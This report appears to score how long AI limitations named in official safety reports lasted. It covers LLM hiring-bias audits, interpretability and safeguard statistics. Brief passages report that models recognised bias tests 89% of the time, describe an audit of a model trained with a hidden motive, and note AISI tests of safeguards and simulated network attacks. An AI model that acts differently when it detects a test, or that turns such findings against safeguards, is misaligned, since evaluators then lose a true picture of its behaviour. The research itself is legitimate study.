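Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, avoided this problem by running one test on 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026:

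1. They collected 6,006 advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States.
2. For each job they created four pairs of candidates with the same education, work history, age and gender. One candidate in each pair had a Black name and the other a White name.
3. They asked each model, acting as a hiring manager, whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview. The model could answer only "yes" or "no".
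4. They counted the pairs in which only one candidate got a "yes".

GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, chose only the White candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. The gap is the difference divided by the number of pairs:

(953 − 443) / 24,024 ≈ 2.1%

No later model significantly favoured White names, and most favoured Black ones.

| Model | Released | Gap in invitation rates |
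|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | May 2023 | 2.12 points in favour of White names |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 0.61 points in favour of Black names |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | July 2024 | 3.01 points in favour of Black names |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | November 2024 | No clear gap |
| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | No clear gap |

Results for gender changed in a similar way. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points, while later models either favoured women, by up to 5.80 points for Claude 3 Haiku, or showed no clear gap. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later fine-tuning first overcorrected the bias and then moved closer to neutral. They did not test this, and a single model is weak evidence about all the models of 2023. They also point out that a screening tool that favours Black applicants still treats applicants unequally.

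Several of the newer models in that study were small, cheap versions. Vohra and Ravikiran tested five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. The models rated applications, gave yes-or-no decisions or ranked candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a statistically significant difference after correction. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between Black and White names was 0.2 points, and the confidence interval included zero.

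### Why audits still find bias

Large audits can detect very small gaps. The margin of error in a paired test is roughly 1.96 × √d / n, where n is the number of pairs and d is the number in which the two candidates got different answers. For GPT-3.5, d was 1,396, so the margin was about 0.3 points. With 1,000 pairs and the same rate of disagreement, the margin would be about 1.5 points, too wide to detect most of the gaps in the later models.

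Averages can also hide unequal treatment of individuals. The smaller Llama model gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. Its overall gap implies that it chose only the Black candidate in about 2,180 of them and only the White candidate in about 1,460. If the two numbers had been equal, the average gap would have been zero, even though thousands of decisions would still have changed with the name. Some of those changes may be due to the particular name, or to small variations between runs, rather than to race.

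*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) found this pattern with Indian surnames, some of them associated with legally protected castes and tribes. Four models showed no significant average difference between the groups. But one model, which had scored an IT résumé 85 out of 100 under both the names Pooja Nadar and Pooja Duraisamy, gave it 55 under Nadar and 78 under Duraisamy after the researchers removed two qualifications. In another case, the protected group's surname scored higher. The researchers picked out these cases after the tests, so the cases show that large differences occur, but not how often.

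Realistic details can bring back a bias that simple tests miss. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) confirmed that instructions to avoid bias almost eliminated it in simple tests. But when they added details such as a company's name, location and culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates. They suspected that language about diversity in one company's description caused the gap, but it remained after they removed that language.

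Models from 2024 and 2025 produced the 12-point gap. The prompts in the two large audits of 2026 neither included a description of a company's culture nor limited the selection to the best tenth of candidates, so the audits do not show whether newer models have the same weakness. Instructions alone probably have not fixed it, since *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that five models in a Japanese setting still favoured women after being told to ignore names and gender.

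The opposite error, missing a bias that exists, is more likely if a model can tell that it is being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran gave models one application under four names and later asked what the request was for. The models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time without prompting. They also ranked the four candidates equal every time, but this is weak evidence of fairness because they also gave equal rankings when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. The researchers therefore based their ranking results on disguised tests, in which the applications also differed in quality.

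Some findings of bias are false alarms. If an auditor makes 36 independent comparisons on a fair model, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95³⁶, or about 84%. An auditor who reports only the most striking comparison will therefore often report bias where there is none.

### What researchers can read inside a model

A model's explanation of its decision may leave out what influenced it. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed. The model's written reasoning never mentioned either. Researchers have to study the model's internal computation to find the cause.

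As a model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. Developers can record them all, but the numbers have no labels. Interpretability researchers try to work out what they represent and how the model uses them.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They found activity that represented Texas before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced it with activity representing California, the model answered "Sacramento", so it had used the state as an intermediate step. Their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. According to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, understanding how the model processed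 a prompt of a few dozen words took several hours of human work.

A newer method turns activations into ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used three copies of a model:

1. The first copy reads a text, and the researchers record its activations at one layer.
2. The second copy receives those numbers and writes a description of them.
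3. The third copy tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone.
4. Training adjusts the second and third copies to make the reconstruction more accurate.

The researchers measured accuracy as the share of variation that the reconstruction captures. Suppose, with invented figures, that one activation has the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 on four texts. Guessing the average, 5, every time gives squared errors of 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20. If the third copy reconstructs the values as 3, 4, 7 and 6, its squared errors are 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 6. Its score is:

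1 − 6 / 20 = 0.7

The trained systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8, leaving 20% to 40% of the variation unexplained. These scores do not overturn the claim that most of a model is inscrutable, because they cover only one layer and measure how much information the description preserves, not how the model produced or used it. The training does not directly reward true descriptions, and some descriptions contain invented details, such as phrases that never appeared in the text.

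The descriptions do capture something that affects the output. When Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the description suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted the change back into activations and added it to the model's own. The new rhyme appeared about half the time.

A test by the model's developer, Anthropic, gives a better idea of how much behaviour the method can explain. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a model trained to have a hidden motive, which caused dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An AI agent investigating the model identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with the new tool and in less than 3% without it. At least 85% of attempts with the tool therefore failed, even though the habits shared a single, deliberately planted cause. An ordinary model's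 behaviour has many causes, and nobody knows them in advance.

Researchers can still use partial knowledge of a model to change it. Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for job applications from each of two groups and used the difference between the averages to find a direction associated with race or gender. They then set every application's value along that direction to the midpoint of the two averages, so averages of 2 and 6 would give 4. This reduced the hiring gaps in open models to less than 2.5 percentage points, and usually to less than one. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

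### Guarantees and rates

In December 2025, AISI reported that the expert effort needed to defeat safeguards differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart, but its testers had found weaknesses in every system they examined.

Bias and weak safeguards are hard to declare solved if "solved" means that a failure never happens. Tests can't establish this because they measure the failure rate on only a sample of possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, far too many to test. By that definition, a single failure is enough to show that the problem isn't solved, however many tests a model has passed.

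Successful tests do limit how high the failure rate could be. Suppose a tester tries n randomly chosen inputs and finds no failures. The highest failure rate p that would still give this result 5% of the time satisfies:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a system passes n tests without a failure, and n is large, its true failure rate could still be about 3 / n. After 3,000 tests, that is about 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in a million uses. The calculation assumes that the test inputs resemble those in real use. The interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which Yoshua Bengio chaired and the UK government published in 2024, acknowledged that spot checks "do not provide quantitative safety guarantees". AISI said its tests could not assure anyone that a model was safe.

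This standard is arguably too strict. No human recruiter could meet it, and a falling rate helps people. With a million Black and a million White applicants, a gap of 2.12 percentage points would mean about 21,000 fewer invitations for one group, while a gap of 0.2 points would mean about 2,000 fewer. Calling both results "unsolved" would hide that difference, which is most of what matters to the applicants.

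That reply is largely right for hiring, provided that auditors report the rate under the worst realistic conditions as well as the average. They should also count how often a name changes an individual decision. A biased model can do more harm than one biased recruiter because many employers may use the same model, so an applicant it rejects may face the same bias elsewhere.

An average rate is less useful for safeguards, because people who want to misuse a model do not choose requests at random and can keep looking for one that works. The effort they need to find one is a better measure. Interpretability could eventually help in both cases, because researchers who understood how a model reached its decisions might rule out a whole class of failures without testing every input.

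### Verdicts

| What is scored | First result to meet the threshold | Position in late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average bias in hiring decisions | For simple yes-or-no tests: five current models, by September 2026 | Gaps are small in simple tests; realistic details produced large ones in 2025 | Narrowed |
| Bias in any decision at all | Not applicable | A single unequal decision keeps the claim true | Cannot be scored |
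| Most inner workings inscrutable | None | Researchers can read some of what a model represents, but cannot explain most of its computation | Persists |
| Safeguards that fail against basic attempts | For the best-protected models and some kinds of request: by December 2025 | Strength varies between models | Narrowed |

The audits of hiring bias used invented or adapted applications, so even a perfect score would not justify labeling the bias "gone" without evidence from real use. In June 2026, according to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face claims that its screening algorithms discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. The claims are unproven, but the case could provide such evidence by revealing records of real hiring decisions.

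## Which kinds of limitation gave way fastest

The eight kinds of limitation contain 40 claims, of which 34 can be scored and compared. Speed here is the number of months from a claim's publication to the first result that met its threshold.

In the table, "≤" means that models had met the threshold by that month, and perhaps earlier. Where only the year is known, the table uses December. A plus sign means that no result had met the threshold by December 2026. For a "narrowed" claim, the date may apply to only one part of the claim.

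| Kind | Claim | Named | Threshold met | Months | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Short context windows | Oct 2023 | Feb 2024 | 4 | Gone |
| Context | No memory of earlier tasks and users | Oct 2023 | Feb 2024 | 4 | Narrowed |
| Mathematics | Practical barrier to formal reasoning | May 2024 | Dec 2024 | 7 | Narrowed |
| Planning | Short plans in ordinary wording | Oct 2023 | Sept 2024 | 11 | Gone |
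| Shallow understanding | Brittleness on new kinds of problem | May 2024 | Apr 2025 | 11 | Narrowed |
| Robots | No effective control of robots | May 2024 | Apr 2025 | 11 | Narrowed |
| Mathematics | Poor results in school competitions | Oct 2023 | Dec 2024 | 14 | Gone |
| Context | Quadratic running costs | Oct 2023 | Dec 2024 | ≤ 14 | Narrowed |
| Shallow understanding | Inferring other people's beliefs | Oct 2023 | Dec 2024 | ≤ 14 | Narrowed |
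| False statements | Commonly inventing facts | May 2024 | Aug 2025 | 15 | Narrowed |
| Robots | High computing costs and delays | Oct 2023 | Apr 2025 | 18 | Narrowed |
| Bias, opacity, safeguards | Safeguards that fail against basic attempts | May 2024 | Dec 2025 | ≤ 19 | Narrowed |
| Planning | Day-long tasks | May 2024 | Feb 2026 | 21 | Narrowed |
| False statements | Regular false answers | Oct 2023 | Aug 2025 | 22 | Narrowed |
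| Cyber security | No evidence of automating sophisticated tasks | May 2024 | Apr 2026 | 23 | Narrowed |
| Mathematics | No complex results that experts lacked | May 2024 | May 2026 | 24 | Narrowed |
| Cyber security | University-level puzzles | May 2024 | May 2026 | ≤ 24 | Gone |
| Planning | Loops and self-correction | Oct 2023 | Dec 2025 | ≤ 26 | Narrowed |
| Bias, opacity, safeguards | Average bias in hiring | May 2024 | Sept 2026 | ≤ 28 | Narrowed |
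| Context | No knowledge of a particular workplace | Oct 2023 | Mar 2026 | ≤ 29 | Narrowed |
| Context | Poor use of long prompts | Oct 2023 | Sept 2026 | ≤ 35 | Narrowed |
| Shallow understanding | Shortcuts that fail on similar problems | Oct 2023 | Nov 2026 | 37 | Narrowed |
| Shallow understanding | Often failing at simple problems | Oct 2023 | Nov 2026 | ≤ 37 | Narrowed |
| False statements | Commonly inventing citations | May 2024 | – | 31+ | Persists |
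| False statements | Not reliably avoiding false statements | May 2024 | – | 31+ | Persists |
| Shallow understanding | Weak reasoning about hidden causes | May 2024 | – | 31+ | Persists |
| Robots | No useful household tasks | May 2024 | – | 31+ | Persists |
| Bias, opacity, safeguards | Most inner workings inscrutable | May 2024 | – | 31+ | Persists |
| Planning | Short plans with disguised names | Oct 2023 | – | 38+ | Narrowed |
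| Planning | Longer projects that need judgement | Oct 2023 | – | 38+ | Persists |
| Context | No updating through use | Oct 2023 | – | 38+ | Persists |
| Shallow understanding | Worse answers to reworded questions | Oct 2023 | – | 38+ | Narrowed |
| Shallow understanding | Facts learned in one direction only | Oct 2023 | – | 38+ | Narrowed |
| Robots | Poor adaptation to changing surroundings | Oct 2023 | – | 38+ | Persists |

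GPT-4 was already on sale when the UK government made its claims, which complicates two of the rows. From the start, GPT-4 could reverse a fact that appeared in its prompt, so that success cannot show how long the claim about one-way facts lasted. The harder part of the claim, about facts learned in training, has no date. The date for inferring other people's beliefs also comes from GPT-4, so a new experiment rather than a new model changed that finding.

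### Counting the claims that still stand

Eleven of the 34 thresholds were still unmet in December 2026. A claim from May 2024 that still stands has lasted at least 31 months, but its final duration is unknown. Statisticians call such observations censored and keep them in the calculation as minimum values, as they do for patients who are still alive when a medical study ends.

Leaving out the claims that still stand would remove the slowest cases. Two of the four claims about robots met their thresholds, after 11 and 18 months. The median of those two alone is 14.5 months, which would make limitations in robots appear to give way almost as fast as those in mathematics. The other two claims have lasted at least 31 and 38 months. With all four included, the median is at least 24.5 months, halfway between 18 and 31.

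The median for all 34 claims is 25 months, or 19 without the standing claims. An average can't be calculated because the standing claims have no final figures, but the median depends only on the middle values.

### The kinds compared

| Kind | Claims | Thresholds met | Met within 24 months | Median months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3 | 3 | 3 | 14 |
| Context | 6 | 5 | 3 | 21.5 |
| Cyber security | 2 | 2 | 2 | 23.5 |
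| Robots | 4 | 2 | 2 | At least 24.5 |
| Planning | 5 | 3 | 2 | 26 |
| False statements | 4 | 2 | 2 | At least 26.5 |
| Bias, opacity, safeguards | 3 | 2 | 1 | 28 |
| Shallow understanding | 7 | 4 | 2 | 37 |

The six kinds in the middle are too close together, and rest on too few claims, to rank. Only the fastest and slowest kinds stand out, and neither placing is secure. One model, o1, overturned two of the three claims about mathematics in the same month. *Humanity's First Exam* supplied the dates for two of the seven claims about shallow understanding, and it was published only in November 2026. If an equally good test had shown models passing a year earlier, both figures would be 25 months, and so would the median. Some limitations may seem to have lasted longer than they did because nobody tested for them sooner.

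How long a limitation lasted often varied more within a kind than between kinds. Claims about context, for example, held for anywhere from four months to more than 38. The subject of a limitation is therefore a poor guide to how long it will last.

### Testing the ranking

The table uses a strict reading of "reliably", under which models must make no more false statements than a competent person. A looser reading would require only that fewer than one reply in ten contain a major error. By OpenAI's own count, GPT-5 with web search met that standard in August 2025, after 15 months. On this reading, the median for false statements would drop to 18.5 months, and that kind of limitation would move from sixth place to second.

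A stricter standard can also be applied to claims that do not use the word. Several thresholds are lenient. Day-long tasks counted at a success rate of about half, and the first complete attack on a simulated network counted with three successes in ten attempts. If every claim about success required nine successes in ten, o1's 74% on the AIME would no longer count in mathematics. The next result on record that meets that standard is full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2026, which overstates the delay because the original claim was about a contest for 16-year-olds. Progress on 9% of research problems would not count either. The median for mathematics would rise from 14 months to between 31 and 33, and context would have the shortest median, at 24.5 months.

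Some evidence from real use also supports 12 of the 23 dated claims: all three about mathematics, four of the five about context, two of the three about planning, both about robots and one of the two about cyber security. In mathematics, the evidence is that researchers have obtained new results with AI. The claims about the other three kinds of limitation have no such support. For example, the results of the broadcasters' audit of AI answers about the news were much worse than OpenAI's own error rate from the same year suggested.

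Dropping the requirement affects the verdicts more than the ranking. If a test result were enough for a verdict of "gone", six limitations would receive it instead of four. The two additions would be day-long tasks and failures on simple problems.

**Tests that became training targets.** Developers have trained models on competition mathematics, the public ARC-AGI puzzles and large numbers of coding tasks. The four claims about school competitions, formal reasoning, brittleness and day-long tasks depend on tests of these kinds. One concern is that models may have memorised answers. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real programming problems. In that analysis, up to 35% of the text models produced matched the benchmark word for word, compared with 18% for similar tasks from other benchmarks.

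All four claims fell within 21 months. Excluding them raises the median from 25 months to 28.5 for the remaining 30 claims and leaves mathematics with one claim, at 24 months. Excluding them is probably too strict, because if training on one set of problems gives a model a skill that works on others, as the new proofs of 2026 suggest, the limitation has really shrunk.

Mathematics therefore ranks first if evidence from use is required, but not if the stricter success rate is applied or the training targets are removed. Context ranks in the top three in every case, mainly because a few claims about it stopped being true very early.

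### Answers that a program can check

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, argues that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five properties that help:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- A check takes seconds.
- Many checks can run at once.
- The result of the check closely follows the quality of the solution.
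- The checker can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

In much of the table, limitations gave way faster on tasks whose results are quick to check. A program can check a short plan or the answer to a competition problem, and the limitations reported for those tasks were overcome in 11 to 14 months. Nobody has a quick way to check a long project that depends on judgement, and the limitation reported for such projects remains.

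Wei also points out that preparation can make checking easier, as an answer key does for mathematics and a good set of tests does for code. A limitation may therefore give way soon after someone builds a checker for it.

Wei's evidence is weaker than it looks. He notes that most proposed benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them so far. But researchers choose benchmark tasks partly because they are easy to check, so progress on other work is less visible. METR's tests with human judges are better evidence, because the same generation of models did worse on them than on automatically scored tasks. The boldest version of Wei's law is that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to check. This prediction is hard to refute because anyone can call an unsolved task impossible.

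Short factual questions don't fit well with the explanation that AI improved fastest on tasks that can be checked automatically. A program can mark thousands of them in minutes, yet GPT-5 gave wrong answers to about half the questions in one difficult set. Kalai and colleagues suggest this is because the usual scoring rewards a guess over "I don't know". If so, automatic checking helps only when the scoring doesn't favour guessing.

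### Quantity, data and the demand for no failures

Some limitations are limits on an amount, such as how much text a model can take in. That limit was easier to overcome than models' limited ability to use the text. Much longer context windows arrived within four months, and better software and more computing power soon made them affordable. According to the dates in the table, models became able to use long prompts up to 31 months later.

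Scarce data is the usual explanation for slow progress in robotics, but data may be scarce mainly where each attempt is slow and hard to check, as when a robot has to wash real dishes. Developers have few recordings of robots working in homes, and the limitations in adapting to new surroundings and doing useful housework both persist. However, π0.5 completed chores in unfamiliar homes after learning almost entirely from other kinds of data. Models in mathematics produced their own training data, which further weakens the usual explanation.

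The last explanation is that some claims demand a higher success rate than others. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model's error rate halves every six months. Going from 50% errors to 10% takes about 2.3 halvings, or 14 months. Going from 10% to 0.1% takes about 6.6 more, or another 40 months. Even at a steady rate of improvement, reaching almost no failures takes roughly three times as long as the stage before it.

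Two pairs of claims support this explanation directly, because one result bears on both halves of each pair:

| Result | Claim it was enough to weaken | Claim it left standing |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 succeeded about 80% of the time in unseen homes | Models cannot control robots | AI cannot do useful household tasks |
| GPT-5 with search made a major error in 4.8% of replies | Models commonly invent facts | AI cannot reliably avoid false statements |

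The model, its training data and its computing power are the same within each row, and only the level of success required differs. The other three explanations therefore cannot account for the gap, so the level of success required seems the best supported of the four, with easy checking second.

AI models went from occasional to consistent success at network attacks within eight months. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's easiest published network attack in three of ten attempts. By December, AISI had reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts on a much harder network.

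Two of the claims that still hold fit none of the four explanations. The first is that leading public models do not update themselves during use, which is true because developers have not built them to. The second is that a model's inner workings are inscrutable. This depends on how well people understand the model, and a more capable model could be harder to understand.

### How the official lists changed

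Two full reports, both chaired by Bengio, followed the interim report that the UK government published in May 2024: the *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026). Each briefly lists tasks that, according to most experts, general-purpose AI could not do.

| Subject | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | Household tasks | Household work | Household work |
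| False statements | "Reliably" avoiding them | "Consistently" avoiding them | Avoiding them "with very high reliability" |
| New ideas | "Entirely novel complex ideas" | – | Mathematics and science needing "novel insight or heavy compositional reasoning" |
| Long projects | – | Projects of several days | Projects of several days |
| Less common languages | – | – | Performing as well as in English |

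Two entries, housework and false statements, appear in all three lists, and both have the verdict "persists". The text around the lists changed more than the lists did. The May 2024 and January 2025 editions stated that models "commonly" invented citations, biographies or facts, while the February 2026 edition says only that they "may" do so. The 2026 edition also describes π0.5 and a Google system that can follow a command such as "clean the kitchen" in an unfamiliar but controlled setting, though unusual objects and unexpected events still cause trouble. This is consistent with the verdict of "narrowed" for controlling robots.

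The entry on new ideas shows that the lists are not a reliable record of progress. The January 2025 edition dropped it, 16 months before the first result that met even the weaker reading of the claim. That edition also reported that o1 scored 83% on a qualifying exam for the mathematics olympiad, compared with 13% for GPT-4o. This may have made the old wording look risky, although a high exam score does not show that a model can produce new ideas. The subject returned in 2026 in a narrower form, and three months later a language model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture.

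Long projects first appeared on the list of limitations in January 2025. The 2026 edition states that the best systems succeeded half the time on software tasks of just over two hours, and 80% of the time only on tasks of 25 minutes. Those were accurate early figures for GPT-5, but the report only used evidence published before December 2025. In the month it came out, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR's Cotra estimated that it could complete tasks of about 12 hours half the time. The entry about projects of several days was still fair, but the two-hour figure given with it was too low by a factor of about five.

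Bengio's team had already recognised this problem. The report's leaders explained in Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they would publish shorter updates between editions. The first, by Bengio and colleagues, came out in October 2025. It reported gold-medal scores at the mathematics olympiad but poor results on simulated office work. The best agents completed fewer than 40% of tasks in a customer service simulation, 30% of 175 tasks in a simulated software company and 12% of open-ended web tasks such as planning a trip. The update also said that AI systems had serious weaknesses in carrying out a whole cyberattack without human guidance. Six months later, a model carried out such an attack on AISI's simulated network, which fits the date in the table.

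Less common languages are a new entry, though the AI100 panel had already named the shortage of data for them in 2021. The 2026 edition cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. Such a large gap, five years after the panel's warning, fits the explanation about scarce data better than anything in robotics does.

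In July 2026 the United Nations published another assessment, the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence's *Preliminary Report* (2026). It does not list impossible tasks, but it names factual accuracy as a continuing problem, on the grounds that fluent text is easier to produce than true text. It also reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026.

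### Objections to the comparison

Official reports list the weaknesses that people are discussing at the time. These are often tasks just beyond the reach of current models, such as a school mathematics contest, and they may be overcome sooner than most. No list from 2023 mentions, for example, that AI could not run a hospital. The median of 25 months therefore applies only to the listed limitations, not to everything AI cannot do. The 2026 edition concentrates on "emerging risks", so a limitation missing from it may have been outside its scope rather than overcome.

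Agreement between the official reports is also weaker evidence than it seems, because their membership still overlaps, as it did in the earlier reports. Bengio also chaired the October update and, according to Mila, the Montreal institute he founded, co-chaired the UN panel's report. The 2026 edition and the verdicts on long tasks rely on the same METR measurements, so any error in those would affect both.

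The wording of the entry on false statements changed from "reliably" to "consistently" and then to "with very high reliability", which is a harder standard. A model could meet the first standard and fail the third, but a reader who compared only the headings would see false statements in every edition and conclude that nothing had changed. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the press release for the 2026 edition carried by AAP, reported that hallucinations had become less common. The standard for long tasks also rose. AISI's 2024 tests began at four hours, and the later lists name projects of several days. Raising the standard keeps a list useful to ministers, who want to know what AI still cannot do, but it also means that a subject can stay on the list after the original claim about it no longer holds.

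### Earlier attempts to score statements about technology

Most earlier studies scored forecasts, which are simpler to score than limitations in one respect, because a forecast with a date either comes true by then or does not. Albright's *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002) reviewed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had expected, in 1967, to arrive by the end of the century. Fewer than half counted as good and timely. According to *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018), about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, compared with fewer than half in every other field.

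Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine features of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. The 2018 study gives their success rates as 38% to 39% for forecasts of up to ten years and 14% for longer ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. These results are a reason not to use the medians as forecasts, since the medians only measure how long some claims lasted.

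Fye and colleagues found that forecasts in government documents needed more interpretation than others, although they succeeded about as often. Limitation claims in official assessments need at least as much interpretation. Six of the 40 could not be scored at all, and many of the rest needed a threshold that their writers had not supplied. Having two people score the same claims separately would show how much the ranking depends on one reading of them.

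Vague wording can also make a record look better than it is. Luu, who scored the predictions of well-known futurists and technologists, found the timing in some of Microsoft's early predictions too vague to score. He gave the economist Bryan Caplan a score of 100%, but Caplan had mostly made very conservative predictions and bet against other people's bad ones. The equivalent in an official report is the statement that models "can fail" at simple problems.

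Larger samples do not automatically solve these problems. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), which set out to check at least 400 long-range forecasts. Open Philanthropy still found the results difficult to learn from. A set of 34 claims, several of which share the same evidence, deserves more caution than that study's forecasts.

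### How to word a limitation so that others can check it

A checkable limitation names the model, the date, the test, the success rate and the conditions. Take the interim report's claim that AI could not reliably avoid false statements. With invented figures, a better version would read:

*In May 2024, GPT-4o with web search made at least one major factual error in 20% of its replies to 1,000 ordinary requests. Trained researchers, given the same requests and an hour for each, did so in 5%. The limitation will have gone when a public model does no worse than the researchers on 1,000 new requests.*

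Each part prevents a particular dispute:

- **Model.** Colour codes like AISI's keep outsiders from testing the same model again. "AI" or "current systems" is vaguer still.
- **Date.** The date should be that of the test. A report may appear months later, as the 2026 edition's figures for long tasks show.
- **Test.** The writers should describe the tasks and keep some of them private, so that a later tester can use similar questions that no model has seen in training.
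- **Success rate.** A rate needs the number of attempts beside it. With 1,000 replies, the margin of error on 20% is about 2.5 percentage points. With 100, it would be about 8.
- **Conditions.** These include the tools, the prompt, the scaffold, the number of tries and any limit on tokens or time.

Test conditions matter most when reporting failures. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) argues that a good result on a well-designed test is much more trustworthy than a bad one, because a model that fails may only need a better prompt. Tests alone therefore seldom justify saying that a model "cannot" do something. By the same calculation used for safeguards, a model that fails 30 independent attempts at equally hard tasks could still have a true success rate of almost 10%. The statement that a model "failed all 30 attempts under these conditions" is less striking, but it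 remains true after the next model succeeds.

Writers should not leave out a limitation just because it has no good test yet. They can state what evidence would change their minds.

A new edition should also quote each old entry in full and give its current status before adding a revised version. Readers in January 2025 would then have learned whether the experts had changed their minds about new ideas or only found the phrase too hard to defend.
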